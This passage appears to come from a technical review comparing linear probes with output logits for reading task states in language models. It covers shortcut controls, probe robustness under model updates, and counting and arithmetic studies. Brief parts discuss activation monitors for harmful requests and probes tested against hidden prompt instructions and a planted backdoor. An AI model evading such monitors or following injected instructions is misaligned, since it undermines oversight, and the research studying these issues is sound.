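Text probability is an especially problematic shortcut in a comparison of probes with logits, because the model's output already contains it. If a probe for validity only detects conclusions to which the model assigns low probability, the logits would give the same information without a probe.

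Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones, so a probe for grammar might be detecting probability instead. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tests for this shortcut by reversing the usual relationship in the training data. Li and Kim trained the probe on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth, then tested it on ordinary sentences. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to label probable sentences ungrammatical and failed.

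Across 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. Training data that exaggerated the usual relationship also lowered accuracy in some models, by up to 2.61 points, so most of the 3.19-point drop may have nothing to do with probability. Someone studying task states could use the same method by training a probe on valid conclusions to which the model assigns low probability and invalid ones to which it assigns high probability.

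Li and Kim also tested the probe at a position where it should fail. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until the word "likes", so a probe on the word before it has nothing to detect. Probes at that position scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above probes with shuffled labels. They therefore counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version by at least 5 points. The same test suits task states that change during a text. For example, a probe shouldn't detect that a door is open before the text gives any hint of it.

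Even with probability ruled out, the probes could still have relied on other shortcuts. Probes trained on grammar worked on 56% of the grammar tests, but also on 11% of the datasets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that the probes read a mixture of grammar and general acceptability, mostly grammar.

### New prompts

A probe that relies on a quirk of its training prompts should get worse when the prompts change. Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted probes on the task with entities and jobs and froze them. They then changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference, or two of these at once. They used each probe to predict when the model's answer would be wrong. The score was the probe's confidence if it chose the same job as the model, and minus that confidence if it chose a different one. The baseline was the gap between the model's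 two highest job logits. The table shows how much higher the probe's AUROC was than the baseline's, averaged over the three single changes and over the two combinations:

| Model | Original task | One change | Two changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
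| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 |

When only one thing changed at a time, the probe beat the baseline on all six models, by 0.100 on average. In the two tests that combined new filler text with another change, its average lead was about 0.07. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the probe did worse than the baseline in both of these tests, by 0.081 with new vocabulary and by 0.149 with a new amount of interference. The probe's lead on the original task was smallest on that model, so a smaller drop could erase it.

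These figures are differences between two scores on the same changed task, so a lead could stay steady while both scores got much worse. That would matter to anyone who wanted to use the probe as an alarm. The result for new vocabulary is also hard to interpret, because a probe with a fixed list of 25 possible outputs can't output a job that isn't on the list, and the paper doesn't explain how it scores those trials. All these changes stay within the same synthetic task, so the results don't show whether the probes would work on, say, a coding agent's notes.

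### New versions of the model

A probe fitted to one version of a model may not work as well after the model is updated. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 79.2%.

Refitting therefore recovered 7.8 of the 15 points, so about half of the decline came from using an outdated probe. Someone who had only the frozen probe might have attributed the whole decline to the model losing track of the task. The other 7.2 points may have been lost because the hidden states contain less information about the pairing, or because that information has become harder for a linear probe to read. This second decline is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Ravulapalli and Chadha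 report no clear trend for a refitted probe on this model. The evidence also comes from a single training run.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested the problem more broadly, with frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four subjects: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Some updates were *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Others were *LoRA* fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

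| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The losses also varied by subject. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. The table summarises 2,520 results, but they come from only two models and four subjects, with repeated layers and random seeds. None of the subjects is a task state like the location of an object, so the percentages may not apply to task-state probes.

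In most cases, the information was still present. When Duan retrained probes in 42 of the cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitting a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of hidden states made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing hidden states from the same prompt.

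Fine-tuning can also shift the logits, which can change the best threshold or logit decoder. A fair comparison on a new version of a model therefore requires refitting both the probe and the logit baseline.

### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Could someone guess the label from the text alone? Look for a baseline that uses only the text, and for a probe on the same model after the researchers removed the part of the prompt that determines the answer.
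2. Do the training data contain near-copies of the test trials, such as the same problem with other names?
3. Did the researchers choose the layer, threshold and weight penalty without looking at the test trials?
4. Does every source, template and format include every label?
5. Where do the labels come from? A keyword rule may partly measure length.
6. If there is a control task, could its shortcut work on the real task too? Check both scores, since the difference can mislead.
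7. Does the probe still work with other wordings and vocabulary, and does the paper report the scores themselves as well as the lead over a baseline?
8. Did the researchers fit the probe on the same version of the model that they tested?
9. Did the logit baseline go through the same controls? A shortcut can raise its score too.

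## Do probes beat the logits when the prompt states the task state?

In the task about Omar, a probe often identifies the right job when the model's answer is wrong, and for some models it does so on more than half of the errors. It is much less clear whether the probe also beats the logits. Only one test directly compared a decoder trained on the hidden state with one trained on the job logits. The hidden-state decoder did no better, but both decoders did so badly that the result is weak evidence.

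### Sixteen models and their mistakes

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran the procedure described earlier on 16 open models, with eight pairs per trial and three random seeds. They reported probe accuracy on errors only for models with at least 30 expected errors in the 200 test trials, which excluded the two strongest models. For the last column, they kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each of the eight names in turn.

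| Model | Model's answer right | Probe right on errors | Probe right, each name asked in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9% | Too few errors | 97.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | Too few errors | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 65.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.7% | 33.9% | 54.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 37.4% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
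| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 63.9% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.0% | 33.7% | 37.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 22.9% | 15.0% | 23.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 22.6% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 20.4% | 29.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.3% | 8.6% | 15.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 10.9% | 7.7% | 10.9% |

On errors, probe accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the present-set baseline of 12.5% (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6, from resampling the models). The probe found the right job in almost two thirds of the errors on OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, but it did hardly better than guessing among the eight jobs on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, and worse on the two weakest models. Models that were better at the task tended to have higher probe accuracy on their errors (rank correlation 0.63).

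Looking only at the model's errors favors the probe, because it sets the model's accuracy to zero and leaves out every trial where the model is right and the probe is wrong. The last column of the table roughly estimates the probe's accuracy on all trials. By that estimate, the probe is more accurate than the model's answers on nine of the 16 models. It leads by about 46 points on Pythia-1.4B but trails by about 6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

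Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate code on eight more models, using four pairs and no filler. The probe was right on 47% to 80% of the errors, compared with a baseline of 25%.

### Why a model loses track of a pair

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) offers a partial explanation for such errors. It found that a model's hidden states at a name and at the matching attribute contain vectors that mark the two as belonging together. The model still has to find the right pair to answer a question.

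In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied that step in nine models with texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied the hidden state at the last token from one prompt into another. They chose the prompts so that the model's new answer would show whether the copied state pointed to a place in the list, the name in the question, or the answer word itself.

In a list of 20 word groups, position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring positions. The other two signals partly compensated. A model can therefore encode roughly where Omar is in the list and still answer with his neighbour's job.

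### Asking about another name

Unreliable retrieval from the middle of a list creates a possible shortcut for the probe. If all of a model's errors involved the middle four names, a probe that always picked one of the middle four jobs would be right on 25% of the errors without any information about Omar.

The query-swap control in the table's last column tests whether the probe reads the pairing. The eight jobs and their order stay the same while the name in the question changes, so a probe that reads the pairing has to change its answer with the name. A probe that relies only on which jobs are present, or on which came last, gives the same answer to all eight questions and gets one right, for a score of 12.5%.

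On average, the probes scored 37.1 points above 12.5%, with an interval of 24.3 to 50.3, and they beat 12.5% on 15 of the 16 models. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the probe also did worse than the baseline on the model's errors. In the repetition with four pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that after a swap, the probe predicted the new name's job 73% to 87% of the time and the old name's job 10% to 13% of the time.

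This is good evidence that most of the probes read which job belongs to the name in the question, but weaker evidence about the errors, because the control pools trials the model got right with trials it got wrong. A preference for certain positions in the list could still account for part of the 19.6 points.

### Using the probe to catch wrong answers

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, it may help detect wrong answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues first tried the probe's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top choice, but this detected wrong answers no better than the model's own logit margin. The average difference in AUROC was 0.003, with an interval of −0.017 to 0.024.

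The signed score described earlier, which turns the probe's confidence negative when the probe and the model disagree, did better.

Suppose the probe picks "sweep" as Omar's job with a confidence of 0.9 in two trials, and the model answers "sweep" in the first and "paint" in the second. Confidence can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one because it doesn't depend on what the model answered. The signed score does, so it is 0.9 for the first trial and −0.9 for the second.

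The score can flag a model's error even when the probe is also wrong. If the model wrongly answers "paint" and the probe wrongly predicts "count", they still disagree, so the score flags the error. The score fails when the probe is wrong on a trial that the model got right, or when both make the same mistake.

Ravulapalli and colleagues compared the signed score with three measures that need no probe:

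| Compared with | Average gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the two highest job logits | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Share of the most common answer in 16 random draws | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the 25 job probabilities | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. Replacing the margin with entropy requires no probe and gains about 0.054 on average, more than the signed score then adds to entropy. The interval for the signed score's gain over entropy includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain. The signed score beat entropy on nine models and lost on seven. Three models, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-1.4B, each gained about 0.2, and without them the average gain would be slightly negative.

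Even a clear gain over entropy would not show that the logits lack the information, because the probe was trained on 400 labelled trials and the three comparison methods were trained on none. A decoder trained on the 25 job logits could also disagree with the model's answer, and its confidence would give a signed score just as the probe's does. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test such a decoder.

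### The direct test

Ravulapalli and Chadha trained such a decoder in their later paper, but to identify the job rather than to detect errors. They used Pythia-1.4B checkpoints from pretraining step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. One decoder read the final hidden state, and the other read the 25 job logits.

Each trial had six pairs, and the test trials used a wording that was new to both decoders. The researchers subtracted the state decoder's log loss from the logit decoder's. A positive difference would favour the hidden state. On the trials that the model itself got wrong, the results were:

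| | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the test trials | 232 | 193 |
| Difference in log loss | −1.811 | −0.007 |
| 95% interval | −2.053 to −1.564 | −0.179 to 0.162 |
| State decoder, accuracy | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Logit decoder, accuracy | 2.6% | 18.1% |

The network calculates the logits from the hidden state, so the early result can't mean that the logits contained more information. Both decoders' accuracy was close to the 4% expected from guessing among the 25 jobs. The state decoder had a much higher loss because it was confidently wrong. On a typical error, it gave the right job about a sixth of the probability that the logit decoder did. Such overconfidence is expected from a classifier with 51,225 parameters and only 20 training examples per job.

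At the final step, the two decoders performed about equally. On all 250 test trials, including those the model got right, the difference was 0.096 in favour of the hidden state, but the interval of −0.051 to 0.238 again included zero. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that the gap between a probe and the model's answer doesn't establish a bottleneck at the output matrix.

That conclusion is fair, but the tie doesn't prove that the logits contain all the information in the hidden state. With six jobs in the prompt, a decoder that could identify only which jobs were present would be right 16.7% of the time. Neither decoder did clearly better than that on the errors, so there is little sign that either recovered the pairing, and their tie is weak evidence about what the logits and the hidden state contain.

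Read without any training, the logits also showed little about the right job. Among the 193 errors at the final step, the right job had the second-highest logit in 43, or 22%, while guessing among the other five jobs would give 20%. The median gap between the right job's logit and the highest logit did shrink over pretraining, from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the end, so the model's chosen job went from about 19 times as probable as the right one to about 5 times.

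The interval covers only the choice of test trials, not a different training sample, wording or model. The test also used the final hidden state, whereas the successful probes in the table of 16 models mostly read earlier layers. A more informative test would give both decoders several thousand trials in one wording and add a third decoder on a middle layer. If the middle-layer decoder were much more accurate than the other two on trials the model gets wrong, that would be a good reason to read activations in this task.

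### How the gap grows during pretraining

Pythia's public snapshots let researchers see when a pairing becomes readable and when the model starts to answer correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted probes to a fixed middle layer at several snapshots of five model sizes. Probe accuracy rose over pretraining in the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and ended between 65% and 71%. In the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, it showed no clear trend and ended near or below the 16.7% baseline.

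For Pythia-1.4B, they also sorted the errors by whether the probe was right and by whether the model gave the right job at least a sixth of the probability among the six jobs present. Each column covers 400 trials:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 330 | 321 | 306 | 272 |
| Probe right, probability at least 1/6 | 11 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| Probe right, probability below 1/6 | 64 | 64 | 134 | 147 |
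| Probe wrong, probability at least 1/6 | 34 | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| Probe wrong, probability below 1/6 | 221 | 210 | 126 | 40 |

The model improved slowly during training, from 70 right answers to 128. The probe improved much faster on the questions the model still got wrong, from 23% right to 83%. Most of the probe's improvement came between steps 8,000 and 143,000, when the model's errors fell by only 49.

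At the end of pretraining, the probe was right on 225 of the model's errors, and in 147 of those the model gave the right job less than a sixth of the probability. These 147 trials seem to be the best evidence for information missing from the output, but the overall pattern of the logits can still identify the right job when its probability is low, as in the counterexample where the model always answers 0. The probe and the model's probabilities also became more closely related during pretraining. At step 1,000, the probe was right on 24% of the errors where the right job had at least a sixth of the probability and 22% of the others. By the end, the figures were 92% and 79%.

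Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each snapshot and did not record which prompt each error came from, so the table can't show whether a particular trial moved between groups.

In a second implementation with its own code, probe accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose from 26.1% to 97.2% during training, while the model's accuracy reached 61.0%. The gap between the two grew by about 18 points with each tenfold increase in training. The results did not clearly show that the probe could read the pairing before the model began to use it in its answers, partly because the probe already beat the baseline at the first snapshot.

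At the final step, the probe in this second implementation was right on 95.3% of the model's errors. Accuracy on errors for the same finished model is therefore 64% with eight pairs, 83% and 95% in two set-ups with six pairs, and 14% for the final-state decoder with a new wording. The set-ups differ in several ways, so it's impossible to say how much of the variation is due to the layer, the wording or the trials. A single figure for how often Pythia-1.4B "has" the right job on its errors would be misleading.

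Later training can also narrow the gap by making the model's own answers more accurate. After its developers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on example conversations, the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, while probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3%. Two further stages of training changed little. Reinforcement learning on code lowered an OLMo-3 model's accuracy with ten pairs from 59% to 51%.

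Outsiders can't yet check all of these results. The public release lacks the saved hidden states and logits from the direct test, as well as the files used to make the table of error groups. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report that a probe was right on 73% of the errors of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but the code that produced this figure is missing. In the earlier study of 16 models, the researchers didn't record which version of each model they downloaded, so a rerun may give slightly different numbers.

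### Pairs that change or apply only in places

The probe's success depends on the prompt stating the pairs simply. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried prompts in which a later instruction overwrites a pair. For example, the list might give Omar "sweep" and a later line give him "paint". In other prompts, a pair applied only within a stated part of the text. On Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy on errors was 30.7% for overwritten pairs and 28.4% for restricted pairs, which they describe as near the present-set baseline.

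Confusion about the rule doesn't seem to explain the failure. Accuracy on the overwritten pairs was 22.1% when the prompt stated that later instructions replace earlier ones, and 24.9% when it didn't. The failure matters because many useful task states change during a job, and the good results above come from lists that never change.

### Two keys and a lot of filler

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports a more striking result from a similar task, where, as mentioned earlier, probe accuracy on errors was 73.9%. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple", give 256 tokens of filler, set KEY2 to "banana" and give more filler, after which the model must give the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the rival value 12 times to make the wrong answer more likely. In a second task, the prompt assigns several values in a row to a single key, and the model must give the first one.

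The study first separates two kinds of error. If the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary isn't one of the roughly 50 candidate words, the model has failed to give an answer of the right type. If it is a candidate but the wrong one, the model has mixed up the values. The probe results for Qwen2.5-3B cover only mix-ups:

| Task | Filler tokens | Probe right, middle layer | Probe right, final layer |
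|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, first value | 256 | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, first value | 512 | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 2%, or one in 50. The stricter standard used for Omar's job is guessing among the values in the prompt. The example prompt for the first task contains two values, so the baseline is 50%, and the example for the second contains three, so it is 33%. Only the 73.9% is clearly above its baseline, and both results with 512 tokens of filler are below theirs.

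Another problem is that the correct value comes first in both example prompts, so a probe could succeed by reading the first value in the text without tracking which key it belongs to. Asking about KEY2 in half the trials, as in the query swap, would test for this. The filler also pushes the model towards the rival value, so an observer who knew that the model had mixed up the two values could often correct its answer by naming the other one.

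The final layer was by far the easiest to read here, while in Pythia-1.4B it was a middle layer. The study gives no figure for what the candidate logits contain.

### Short biographies and misleading prompts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read facts stated in more natural text. Their passages describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They apply simple probes to a middle layer of Tulu-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, to detect any name, country, job or food at each token. They then match each attribute to the name whose hidden state fits it best, using the part of the vector that marks which words belong together.

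They built the probes from plain template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of correctly decoded facts divided by the number of facts in either the decoded list or the true list. If the probes decoded six facts and five of them were among the six true ones, the score would be 5/7, or 0.71. On these ordinary texts, the probes scored within 10% of asking the model directly, which the researchers treated as an upper limit.

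The probes had an advantage when something pushed the model towards a false answer. Feng and colleagues tested instructions hidden in the prompt, a backdoor planted through training, and gender stereotypes about jobs. In all three settings, the facts the probes decoded were more faithful to the passage than the model's answers. That is a practical reason to read activations, but the comparison is again with the model's answers, so it doesn't show what a decoder trained on the logits would have found.

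### A map that the model builds from the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a case between a stated and a computed task state. They gave each square of a grid an arbitrary word and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The walk reveals which words are neighbours, but the prompt never describes the grid.

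They didn't train a probe. They averaged the hidden states of each word over recent occurrences and measured whether neighbouring words had similar averages:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words lie in a row and their averages are single numbers. Averages of 0, 1 and 2 give E = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33, while averages of 0, 2 and 1 give E = (4 + 1)/6 = 0.83, so a lower value means a better map. A second measure correlated distances between hidden states with distances on the grid. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, the map generally improved as the walk went on, though in a few cases it later got worse.

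The model reliably named a neighbouring square when the walk was part of its own reply and it only had to continue the walk, but it often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and it had to begin a new reply. The two conditions differed by only a few tokens of instructions and formatting, and the hidden states along the walk reflected the grid about equally well in both.

The models were also poor at using the map for a new task. After the walk, Lepori and colleagues gave the models examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and asked for the next answer. Accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid was around 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so failure to work out the rule can't fully explain the low accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line but very poorly on grids.

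Lepori and colleagues describe the map as largely "inert", meaning that it is in the hidden states but has little effect on the answer. They also measured the map at the words in the examples of the rule, where the hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully than they had during the walk. Both measurements compare many words, so they can't show what is in the single hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes its logits. The map may never have reached that position in a usable form. If so, a probe there would fail too, and the information would have been lost between two positions in the text, before the output matrix was applied.

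## Do probes beat the logits when the model has to compute the task state?

When the task state is a count, a comparison or a sum, probes often beat the model's answers by a wide margin. It is mostly unknown whether they also beat the logits, because the studies' main results compare probes only with the answers. One experiment on program variables compared the probe with the logits, and the probe did not beat them on any of the six models.

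Ravulapalli and Chadha list three requirements for a decisive test. The prompt must not contain the value of the state, the model must make enough errors, and the probe must be compared with a calibrated baseline based on the candidate logits. The first two are hard to meet together. A long program that sets x to 3 and adds 4 may contain a 7 for some other purpose, and the probe could be reading that 7 instead of the value of x. If the program is short enough to rule that out, the model may almost never get x wrong.

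### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Three answered 8 or 14. Two of those three answered correctly when the words were separated by commas.

Venkatesh tested whether the network tracked the count by fitting a linear regression at each layer to predict it from the last token's hidden state. The 13 prompts had lists of 3 to 15 words, and each prediction came from a regression fitted on the other 12 prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, R², the share of the variation in the counts that the predictions explain, was above 0.99 at every layer.

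For the output, Venkatesh applied the model's final rescaling and output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. This method, the *logit lens*, shows which number would have the highest logit if the network stopped at that layer. The wrong number took over late:

| Model | Answer for ten apples | Layer where the wrong number settles | Share of depth | R² of the probe there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
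| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 14 | 87.5% | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 26 | 92.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 24 | 85.7% | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | 10 | None | – | – |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the right number, 10, stayed among the top five until the last layer but ranked behind 8. Venkatesh concludes that a late part of the network overwrites a correct count.

The logit lens results don't fit that account well. Just before 8 took over in the 1B model, the top number was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so one wrong number replaced another. When Venkatesh switched off the part of layer 14 that writes the 8, the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words became 16, and the model didn't answer correctly for any of the six lists tested.

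Another, simpler explanation for the probe's success is that it detects the prompt's length. In all 13 prompts, the count equals the length of the list and the rest of the text stays the same, so the probe could get the count from any trace of prompt length. A list of nine apples and one banana would distinguish count from length, because the right answer is nine but the list has ten items. Venkatesh gave the models such lists but fitted the probes only to lists without a mismatched item.

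A fair test of the logits would need many more prompts and a decoder trained on the logits of the number tokens, because one prompt with 10 in the top five can't show whether those logits change with the count.

### Objects and exercises

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models on pictures of one to nine objects. Most of the probes predicted the true count with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) above 80%, and the score for Qwen3-VL-8B was almost perfect. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose each probe's layer by its score on held-out pictures.

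They also trained probes to predict the model's own answer and found that these probes used different directions from the probes for the true count, especially when the probes were nonlinear. They interpreted this as a misalignment between what the model encodes and what it outputs. But two neural networks can compute the same thing with quite different weights, so a small overlap between nonlinear probes is weak evidence of such a misalignment.

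Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, moved from pictures to video. They cut exercise videos into 32,233 clips with exactly 1 to 20 repetitions, and generated 10,000 four-second animations in which, for example, a disc flashes 1 to 20 times. They asked two models for the count and trained a logistic regression probe on the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, using 1,000 labelled clips. With about equally many clips per count, the results were:

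| Clips | Model | Average error, answer | Average error, probe | Within one, answer | Within one, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 | 37.9% | 50.3% |
| Exercise | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| Animation | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 | 16.1% | 91.4% |
| Animation | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 | 17.5% | 92.5% |

Always answering 10 would give an average error of 5.0, so three of the four sets of answers were worse than that constant guess. The probe learns the range of counts from its labels, but the prompt doesn't include that range.

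The probe's largest lead comes from the animations, but they are a doubtful test of counting. At the study's standard 16 frames per clip, a disc that flashes 20 times completes more than one cycle between frames, so the frames don't show the separate flashes. A probe can still succeed if each count produces a different pattern in the frames.

The exercise clips are better evidence for Cosmos-Reason2, which received a median of 57 frames. Clips with more repetitions tend to last longer, but a predictor that used only the duration had nearly twice the probe's relative error (0.57 compared with 0.30).

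### Is a linear probe a fair rival to the output layer?

Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that their probe has no more capacity than the model's output layer, because both apply a linear map to the same vector, apart from a rescaling step. They reason that if the probe finds the count but the model's answer is wrong, the failure must be on the output side.

Equal capacity means the probe can't have computed the count through nonlinear steps of its own. But the probe still has the advantage described earlier, that only it was trained on labelled examples of this task.

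Suppose the hidden state contains a number c, equal to the count, and the logits of "one", "two" and "three" are c − 0.5, 2c − 2 and 3c − 4.5. The highest logit is then always the right one. If the last constant is −2 instead of −4.5, "three" wins every time:

| Count | "one" | "two" | "three" | Answer | "three" minus 2.5 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | three | −1.5 | one |
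| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | three | 1.5 | two |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 7 | three | 4.5 | three |

A probe on this hidden state would recover the count perfectly, but the model's answer would be right only a third of the time. The logits also contain the count, and correcting them with a single constant would make every answer right.

Something similar may have happened in the real models. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the logits of the words "one" to "twenty", the highest was "fifteen" in Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" in Cosmos-Reason2 across the whole range of counts. Misplaced constants would produce this pattern, but so would logits that don't depend on the count. Training a decoder on those 20 logits could distinguish the two cases.

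The probe and the written answer also don't always depend on the same hidden state. The models output 14 as a "1" followed by a "4", and the "4" comes from a later hidden state. For counts of ten or more, the state that the probe reads therefore determines only the first digit of the answer.

### Which number is larger?

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models could compare two numbers in the same notation without error. With mixed notation, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while linear probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

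A linear probe could make the comparison itself, by subtracting one stored size from the other. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by training separate probes to estimate each number's size and comparing the estimates. The estimates were too noisy to rank numbers less than about 15% apart. A probe trained directly on the comparison did much better for four of the seven models, which suggests their hidden states contained a comparison as well as the two sizes.

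The comparison favored the probes over the models' answers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, much as Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logical conclusion. Fitting a threshold on the difference between the two numbers' log-probabilities might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Yuchi and colleagues also took the answers from a prompt with one worked example and the hidden states from a prompt with none, so the two came from different runs.

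In their experiments, most of the gap between the probes and the models' answers disappeared once the models were also trained on labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the answers' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for probes on the original models. Fine-tuning still isn't a substitute for a logit baseline, because it can change the hidden states as well as how the model reads them.

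### Adding three-digit numbers

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and read the hidden state at the equals sign. Probes on the later layers predicted the first digit of the correct result with more than 90% accuracy.

Whether the digit could be read depended on the type of probe. A regression that predicted the digit as a single number, then rounded the result, failed at every layer. A *circular probe*, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, worked about as well as a small neural network. The digits are spaced 36 degrees apart, so 108 degrees means 3. Logistic regression, with separate weights for each digit, also worked.

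Sun and colleagues selected the sums so that the model got the first digit wrong in half of them. The probe's 90% therefore can't be compared with the model's usual accuracy. Guessing among ten digits is also too low a baseline, because the prompt narrows the first digit to two options. In 327 + 471, the first digits add up to 7, so the result must start with 7 or, if there is a carry from the tens, 8. Ignoring carries would give the right digit in about 57% of randomly chosen sums, but the figure may differ for sums selected this way.

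To check whether the probe was doing the addition, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks on layer 5. These networks recovered the digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes couldn't recover the first digit of the result until much deeper in the network. They conclude that the probe refines partial information about the result that the model has already computed. The test makes that plausible, but it shows only that a probe trained on 560 sums couldn't add the numbers in the form they take at layer 5. A later layer may hold them in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

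The same probes can flag wrong digits with more than 90% accuracy, but the only baseline in the main results is the 50% accuracy of always giving the same verdict.

### Before the model shows its working

A model that writes out its reasoning can compute a value before writing it down. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked for when the model computes each value in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000 others.

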